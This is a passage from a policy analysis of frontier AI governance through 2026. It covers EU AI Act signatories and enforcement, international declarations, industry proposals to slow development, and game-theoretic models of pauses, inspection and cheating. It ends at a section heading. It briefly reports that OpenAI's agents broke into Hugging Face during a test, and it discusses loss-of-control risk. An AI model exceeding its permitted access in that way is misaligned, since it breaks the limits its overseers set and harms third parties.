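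About 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, according to Kroet (2025). Anthropic also signed. The European Commission later listed 28 signatories and now lists 21. No leading developer has left. The eight no longer listed are small organisations such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one, AI Studio Delta, has joined.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the rest of the code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. xAI must therefore show in some other way that it meets the law's transparency and copyright requirements. For an agreement about catastrophic risk, xAI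 is closer to a member than a holdout, because the chapter it signed is the one that covers it.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that the US government also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Most of the leading American companies signed anyway. The underlying duties applied to them whether or not they signed, so signing added few obligations and made their legal position clearer. Unlike an outsider in the ten-country game, Meta can't free-ride unless it stops offering its models in Europe.

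### Chinese developers

No Chinese developer appears on any version of the Commission's list. The AI Act still applies to those that offer models in the EU, including by posting a model's files for anyone to download. But a company that releases its model for free may have few obligations. DeepSeek-V3, the basis of the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025, had 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments of text. Training compute is usually estimated by multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the EU's threshold for the most advanced models. The developer of a freely licensed model below the threshold needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, but is exempt from most of the documentation requirements. However, the Commission can apply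 the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if it considers the model dangerous enough, and newer Chinese models may well exceed the threshold.

Enforcement would be difficult in either case. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. Italians could still download the model or use it through other companies. The EU can act against a European company that builds a product on a Chinese model, but, like California, it has little power over a foreign developer that gives its models away.

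### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply.

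Non-signers face the same maximum penalties as signatories, but they have to persuade regulators that their own methods are good enough. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. For a company like Meta, refusing to sign therefore mostly means more questions from regulators and the risk of a larger fine if something goes wrong.

The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. If this developer made a fifth of its sales in the EU, at a profit of 30%, leaving would cost it €2.4 billion a year, twice the largest possible fine, so it would do better to stay even if it expected to be fined. If it made only a twentieth of its sales there, leaving would cost €0.6 billion a year, and it might leave to avoid a fine. The power to restrict access matters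 because some developers might otherwise find it cheaper to pay than to comply.

The EU may struggle to use these powers well. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. The Commission now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and a tool for anyone to report a suspected violation. Both would help it learn of an accident before the company announced it.

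### Products that arrive late or stay away

A developer can avoid a rule on sales by not selling. Several AI products reached Europeans months after other customers.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Main legal concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition rules for large platforms |
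| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Not specified |

All four delays ended before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply, so they are evidence about European digital law in general. They show that companies will postpone a launch when the legal position is unclear, but the companies eventually launched in Europe because the market was too large to give up.

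Meta has gone further with its Llama models, whose files it publishes. In July 2024 it announced that it would withhold from the EU the versions that handle images as well as text, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licences for two later generations of Llama denied individuals and companies based in the EU the rights to such versions, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with them.

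The Commission anticipated this kind of manoeuvre in guidelines of July 2025. If a developer clearly excludes the EU when it releases a model, and another company builds that model into a product it sells there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. That company then has to meet a provider's duties, perhaps without knowing how the developer trained the model.

Withholding an AI product from Europe protects Europeans from some dangers but not others. If a chatbot gives poor medical advice, people who can't use it aren't harmed by it. But a criminal in another country can use a model that isn't sold in the EU to attack a European hospital's computers. For that kind of risk, withdrawal leaves Europeans exposed and reduces Europe's leverage over the developer.

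### Would developers leave Europe?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and it has since opened offices in several EU countries. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that the law could lead innovative companies to move their activities abroad. In 2025, about 40 large companies signed a petition to "stop the clock" on the law. Mistral also signed the petition, but it then signed the code of practice and stayed in Paris.

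The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's weakness in technology owes less to regulation than to its fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty in attracting foreign talent. These problems are older than the AI Act, so we can't work out how much the law has cost by comparing European and American investment in AI.

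Moving would also help companies less than the warnings imply. A French developer that relocated to Texas would have the same duties when it sold its model in France. The risk of relocation is greatest for new companies that plan to sell elsewhere first. They can postpone the cost of compliance by starting in the United States and entering Europe once they can afford lawyers. This would shift some jobs and investment, but it would not necessarily make AI more dangerous, since small companies rarely build the most capable models. There is little evidence so far that the AI Act has pushed frontier development out of Europe. Most of that work was already in the United States and China when the law was written, so little of it could leave.

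### Was the 2026 delay a response to competition?

A 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. These rules were due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

Competition was part of the argument for the delay. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report to the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because of burdensome regulation. The United States was also pressing Europe, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

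There was also a practical reason, which was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late and many governments were unprepared. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

The choice of which rules to delay fits the practical explanation better than a retreat under pressure from foreign AI developers. The rules for general-purpose models, which the US government and Meta had attacked most directly, became enforceable on schedule. The postponed rules affect many European banks, hospitals and manufacturers, several of which had lobbied for a pause. The same amendment added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Competitive pressure probably made governments more willing to grant the delay, but they kept the part of the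 law that deals with frontier AI.

### From Bletchley to Paris

The international declarations began with support from more of the important countries. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight states, including the United States and China, recognised the risks of frontier AI there, as Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit* reports, but they accepted no limits on their own conduct.

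A smaller group took up technical work. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU endorsed cooperation on AI safety science in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The United States was among them, but China was not. Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul that, before the following summit, they would publish plans for handling severe risks. They included Google, Meta, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI.

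That summit took place in Paris in February 2025. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, describes how the French government played down the risks and left the companies' Seoul promises off the programme. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

Their reasons were very different. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his summit speech. Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. Campos and Touzet read Britain's refusal as a possible defence of the Bletchley approach, and suggested that Britain and the EU might form a bloc for managing AI risks. Some governments decline to sign because a text requires too much and others because it requires too little,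 so a missing signature is poor evidence of what a government wants.

### The Call for Control

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes a group of Western leaders who decided to start without the United States because they thought it reluctant to address AI's risks. In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president organised a new statement. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to join within ten minutes of receiving a text from Støre. Carney wanted a global body for "technology stability" that would help set norms and limits.

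The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September. It declares that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and makes three requests:

- Companies should develop safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region to get expertise.
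- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches dangerous levels of capability.

The statement does not bind the leaders who signed it. Eight of the countries belong to the EU, whose law already requires developers to test their most advanced models. The third and most ambitious request is only that governments explore the idea.

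Reports differ on the number of countries. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, gives 22. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21. The Finnish list has 22 names from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and one signatory is the president of the European Commission.

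The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent at the launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions that declining to sign the statement is different from opposing it. France was probably not opposed, since it had asked the UN Security Council to discuss AI that same week and was talking to Carney about regulation. Britain had its own plan. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that his country wanted to be an "honest broker" on global AI standards. The statement remains open to other leaders.

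### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

President Emmanuel Macron gathered around 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, most of them by video. Governments and companies signed the resulting Paris Call, which begins with a commitment to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and build a public collection of testing methods.

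Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to install mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Everyone agrees to share information about serious incidents, but they agree only to explore whether a permanent arrangement for doing so would help.

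The first reports gave six countries and ten companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and notes that the list was still being updated. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, having added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also listed nine companies:

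- Anthropic
- Black Forest Labs
- Cohere
- Domyn
- Hugging Face
- Microsoft
- Mistral
- OpenAI
- Synthesia

The tenth company on the Canadian list was Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. Neither government explains why the Dutch list leaves it out, so the company may have withdrawn or the list may contain a mistake. The Canadian text omits "verification", which the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include among the areas that need quick results.

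*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign the call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Neither list includes xAI, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

| Country | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris summit, February 2025 | Call for Control, at launch | Paris Call, Dutch list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
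| United States | Yes | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Britain | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Britain, France and Japan signed the autumn's second declaration but not the first. Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control are on the Dutch list, so the coalition's membership changed more than it grew. Germany, Spain and Singapore are among the countries that signed only the first declaration.

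### Does the Paris Call lack force?

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thinks the Paris Call is too weak. The text sets no common limit on risk, so each developer can decide for itself when a model is too dangerous to release. It has no deadlines and no penalty for breaking a promise. Phrases such as "where appropriate" leave developers to judge how much outside testing they need. Aguirre had already asked governments in September to do much more, including licensing AI companies, halting the most dangerous work and barring from their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

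The Paris Call and the Montreal Protocol both began modestly, but the Paris Call lacks the protocol's binding limits, trade measures against outsiders and regular meetings to tighten its terms. It gives Google and Meta no reason to sign beyond protecting their reputations.

There is a reasonable case for it as a first step. Shared test methods and incident warnings are useful to participants even if others refuse to join, and a promise that demands so little is unlikely to make any developer move abroad. The promise to be able to shut down a model also applies during training and internal use, which the AI Act may not cover. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, have both made this promise and would be breaking their word if they ignored it.

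Voluntary promises have sometimes become requirements. The plans for severe risks that companies voluntarily promised in Seoul resemble those now set out in the EU's code and California's law. The Seoul promises were not the only cause, since EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on the day the summit opened. But companies that had already written such plans had less reason to oppose a law that required them. Meta published its plan in February 2025, five months before it rejected the EU's code.

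The Paris Call has had little follow-up. Three days after the meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing their methods for testing advanced AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) specifies that the agreement creates no legal rights or obligations.

### Rival promises

Google did not join the Paris Call, but it has signed other commitments, including the EU's code, which is more demanding. In early December 2026 it also joined Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten general commitments that came out of a meeting hosted by King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* says it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

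The US government declined the declarations, then arranged its own "morally binding" commitment, which the heads of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September, eight days after the Call for Control. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. LaCasse reports that the White House has since agreed on deadlines with the developers. The developers are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by the end of 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by the end of January 2027.

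These deadlines make the American commitment more specific than the Paris Call in one respect, although nobody has announced what happens to a company that misses them. A developer can also choose among several sets of promises and sign whichever is easiest to meet. Governments could limit this mild form of regulatory arbitrage by agreeing on the same tests and reporting forms. Europeans could then compare results even from a developer that accepted only the American text.

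### What Washington, Beijing and the UN have proposed

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The United States is therefore the more explicit holdout, although China signed neither of that autumn's declarations.

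The two governments have nevertheless begun talking about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a joint dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

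China's phrase is very close to the main principle of the Call for Control. A norm of human control may be spreading to governments that have not signed the Call, but the principle is so general that it rules out almost nothing. An incident channel is a more concrete gain. If an AI agent escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick explanation could keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. Limits on development would require the American and Chinese governments to agree on what each must stop doing, and neither has said publicly what it would give up.

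On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. The General Assembly could adopt a framework by majority vote, but its resolutions do not bind states. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

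Britain may have a better chance of bringing in the United States and China in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes both. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use this position to lead on preventing loss of control of AI, but needs both countries' support. The G20 decides by consensus, however, so either country could insist on a text that requires nothing it isn't already doing.

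## Slowing AI development while a rival continues

The declarations of autumn 2026 ask developers to test their models and share information, but not to slow down. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible, and in September the heads of four leading companies said they favoured one. Meta's chief executive and the heads of the Chinese developers were not among them. Whether the four companies could safely slow down without these holdouts depends on how far behind the holdouts are and how much of their progress they owe to the four.

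### From the July letter to the antitrust suit

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for people to control the results. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but does not ask for the slowdown itself. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, though their signatures don't bind the companies.

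Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to pause its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for it: the Hugging Face incident, and the growing role of AI in building its own successors. He thinks that even an extra year or two, if companies spent it on safety, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

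- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The second step would create a partial coalition, because it leaves out China's developers. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

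In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A holdout could make the same complaint, because a slowdown that preserves everyone's position favors the leader, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty favored countries that had already tested a bomb.

Six days after the essay appeared, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that companies need not wait for one, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A longer version of the article, by Huamani (2026), adds that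 the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company deciding to slow down on its own. If a court accepted this, American developers could form a coalition only with the government's help. Without that help, a developer could only slow down alone, which is the option competition makes hardest.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to legislation. One proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The essay also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

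### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Several companies' safety policies already provide for a rival that goes ahead. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework makes the milder point that its precautions will protect society only if other developers take similar ones. Anthropic once promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The February 2026 revision of its policy dropped that promise and made any delay depend partly on whether the company was ahead of its competitors.

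These clauses make more sense for misuse, where one unprotected model already undercuts everyone's safeguards, than for loss of control, where each developer that relaxes its safeguards adds to the risk. If several companies have such clauses, one holdout can let them all relax. OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the rival limits how far its standards can fall, but that limit depends on how the least careful company behaves.

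### Why a halted leader may stay ahead longer than expected

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate predates the models of late 2026. It also compares only models that companies have released, so it can't measure the gap between their internal ones.

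A leader that is seven months ahead may be able to stop for longer than seven months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that does its own research and also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower advances 16.7 points a month, which keeps it six months behind. In a simple version of Gan's model, about 13.3 of those points come from the leader and 3.4 from the follower's own research. If the leader stops, the follower is still 31 points behind after six months, and its speed has dropped to 7.5 points a month. It catches up only after 12 months.

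Gan inferred how much the follower learns from the leader instead of measuring it. He worked backwards from the six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his full model, these assumptions imply that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. In the simple version, a four-month gap with the same catch-up time would imply 94%, and an eight-month gap 58%. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, a six-month gap would give the leader only six months before the follower caught up.

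*America First*, an openly speculative essay, proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models have already shown. A coalition could estimate how long it could pause far better from this measurement than from a ranking of models.

### When domestic limits raise the world's risk

Gan next compares rules the leader might adopt while the follower races. The comparison covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe from the leader's systems alone, another figure from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The leader normally uses half its computing power to make models more capable and 5% for safety research.

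The table shows the percentage chance of catastrophe under each rule. The first three columns of figures assume that the danger from both countries ends once either completes the period, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. In the last column, both countries continue to the end.

| Leader's policy | World | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | World, if both continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
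| Full speed | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 |
| 12-month pause, all computing to customers | 71 | 53 | 18 | 96 |
| Full-speed research, 25% on safety | 57 | 41 | 16 | 99 |
| 5% on research, 25% on safety | 41 | 11 | 31 | 86 |
| 0.85% on research, 25% on safety | 67 | 4 | 64 | 67 |
| 2.5% on research, 5% on safety | 57 | 24 | 33 | 83 |
| 0.85% on research, 5% on safety | 72 | 13 | 59 | 72 |
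| Researchers must use older models | 87 | 51 | 36 | 97 |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 |

With the follower racing, each of the last two rules makes the world less safe than no rule. If Gan ignores the follower, requiring researchers to use older models cuts the leader's risk from 75% to 68%, and the monthly limit cuts it to 65%.

The reason is when the delays occur. A monthly limit barely affects the early stages, when models are less dangerous, but it slows the leader near the end. This gives the follower time to reach the same high level of capability having done less safety research, so the world faces two very dangerous programmes for longer. A fixed division of computing power spreads the delay across the whole period, so the follower has less opportunity to catch up when models are most capable.

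Amodei's proposed wait resembles the rule on older models. Gan didn't test Amodei's version, which Amodei wants to combine with outside testing and other requirements, so the 87% figure isn't a forecast of its effect. Legislators should still ask how such a rule would affect a foreign rival as well as the companies that must obey it.

How a company uses a pause matters as much as the pause itself. Spending twelve months on safety research reduces the world's risk to 29%, compared with 71% if the company spends that time serving customers. The benefit also depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish makes everyone safe. Without that assumption, even a pause spent on safety research leaves the risk at 94%, because the follower still goes through the entire dangerous period.

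### Why a mutual pause weakens with time

If the follower pauses too, the leader can stop for longer than 12 months without losing its position. In Gan's main case, a joint pause of 12 months leaves a 27% risk, barely lower than if the leader paused alone. A joint pause of 36 months leaves a 2.3% risk. But either country might secretly resume work.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being caught in time gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country resumes work and the cheating country gets 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for keeping the agreement.

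The longer a pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to find a secret programme before it overtakes the paused leader. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so that their computing power doubles every six months. Under that assumption, a follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. One that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months.

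Shorter warning times require more inspection, which costs money. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspection, since that is all each gains from cooperating. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 buys enough monitoring to discover a secret programme after 18 months on average. That level of monitoring has a 32% chance of discovering the programme within 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the two countries would rather race than pay for adequate inspections.

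Several changes move that date:

| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to resume work | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |

Shared safety research helps by making cooperation itself less dangerous, and so worth more to both sides.

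These dates illustrate a mechanism but can't be used to predict how long a treaty would last. Gan writes that the values he assigns to survival and strategic control are not based on any evidence, and the cost of monitoring is invented too. When he replaces the game's mild risks with those of his own scenario, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a 32% chance of discovery, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Governments that fear a catastrophe would probably insist on a much higher chance of discovery.

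The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. If members of an agreement freeze their models but keep buying chips, the visible gap stays the same while they have less time to respond to cheating.

### Two firms that could slow down without a treaty

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

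The outcome depends on the disaster rate and three other quantities: α, how strongly a firm's profit grows with its own capability; β, how strongly a rival's capability reduces that profit; and *g*, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, always racing no longer makes sense, but keeping pace with safety does. Between the two values, either racing or keeping pace with safety can last.

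With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. If safety research speeds up so that *g* = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The firms then give up less speed by waiting for safety research, so restraint becomes attractive at a lower level of danger.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a disaster rate of 0.9 and a leader slightly ahead. Both firms would do better if both slowed down. But if the rival will always race, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once. That small difference is enough to keep the race going. A believable promise from the rival to slow down could end the race without any change in the danger or the profits.

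Secrecy makes such a promise harder to believe. When firms see each other's models only after release, one can build a lead in private before the other notices. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if the delay between building and releasing a model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the effective delay, which supports Amodei's first step. Evaluators can't do this for a holdout that refuses to admit them.

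The model may understate firms' willingness to slow down, since they count only their own lost profits and ignore the harm to everyone else.

### Could self-interest produce a moratorium?

Governments have more at stake than profits. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a ban on developing superintelligence can serve a state's own interests, contrary to the common view that each state must race because the other will. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

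In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while one that wins after pausing has none. A safe victory has a value of 1, and *C* is the harm from losing control, so *C* = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. The outcome also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

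Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low and neither state is ahead. Under their formulas, both states race if *C* is below about 1.6. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Now suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it has too much to lose from an accident, while the laggard races because its best hope is to take risks that the leader won't. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion", and it is the one that most resembles a coalition with a capable holdout. The holdout refuses because its position is weak, even though both states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

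They also argue that governments see the danger as increasingly serious, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes. This evidence is weaker than the mathematics might make it seem, because a government can open a safety institute without believing that losing control would be several times worse than losing the race.

### How the models' assumptions differ

| | Gan | Fudenberg and Koh | Roussel and colleagues |
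|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two countries | Two firms | Two states |
| When the follower's work is dangerous | Throughout the period studied | Only if it sets the frontier | Only if it wins |
| Learning from the leader | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden progress | Yes | In one version | No |

All three models have two players, so none covers the case where several leaders agree and another capable developer does not. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. A promise between two companies benefits both less if a third can overtake them.

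In the models, both sides also have the same view of the danger, but holdouts may refuse because they see it differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that put the disaster rate at 0.9 might slow down if its rival did, but a rival that put it at 0.3 would keep racing. Showing that rival convincing evidence of the risk might achieve more than offering it a fairer agreement.

Only Gan includes diffusion, which works against leakage because a holdout that depends on the leaders' ideas slows down when they stop. But the model leaves out leakage, such as engineers and customers moving to the follower. Leakage would give the leader less than 12 months.

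Open weights, meaning model files anyone can download, speed up diffusion. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the time a halted leader stays ahead. In July 2026 Anthropic declined to sign an industry letter in favour of open weights. According to Willison (2026), it called instead for action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A coalition that stopped its own training but kept publishing its best methods would lose much of the time it was trying to gain.

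### A coalition without one capable developer

If the holdout is well behind and learns mostly from the members, the members can slow down for a limited time without losing their lead. Mild precautions may hardly affect that lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would shift the race by only 1% to 2%, against a tenfold American advantage in computing power. A full stop could reduce the lead more, so members would need to know how quickly the holdout could advance without them before choosing how long to stop.

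If the holdout is nearly level, the members have much less time. When Gan gives the follower as much computing power as the leader and removes diffusion, the follower closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. If the holdout is already ahead, the members' restraint does not slow the frontier, but it still removes the risk of an accident in their own laboratories, as it did for A and B in the three-developer example.

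In each case the members would also have good reason to share their safety research with the holdout, since this could make it safer. Gan's 12-month pause leaves a 94% risk if both countries continue to the end, but the risk falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety. The members would need to choose carefully what to share, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful and help the holdout catch up.

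## Draft AI treaties and their plans for holdouts

Three published designs for an international AI agreement describe how members would treat countries that don't join. They differ most on who must join first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, would start with the United States and China, while two London organisations, ControlAI and Conjecture, would start without either. Robert Trager and colleagues would let any willing group of countries begin and use access to their markets to bring in the rest. No government has adopted any of these designs.

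### Starting with the United States and China

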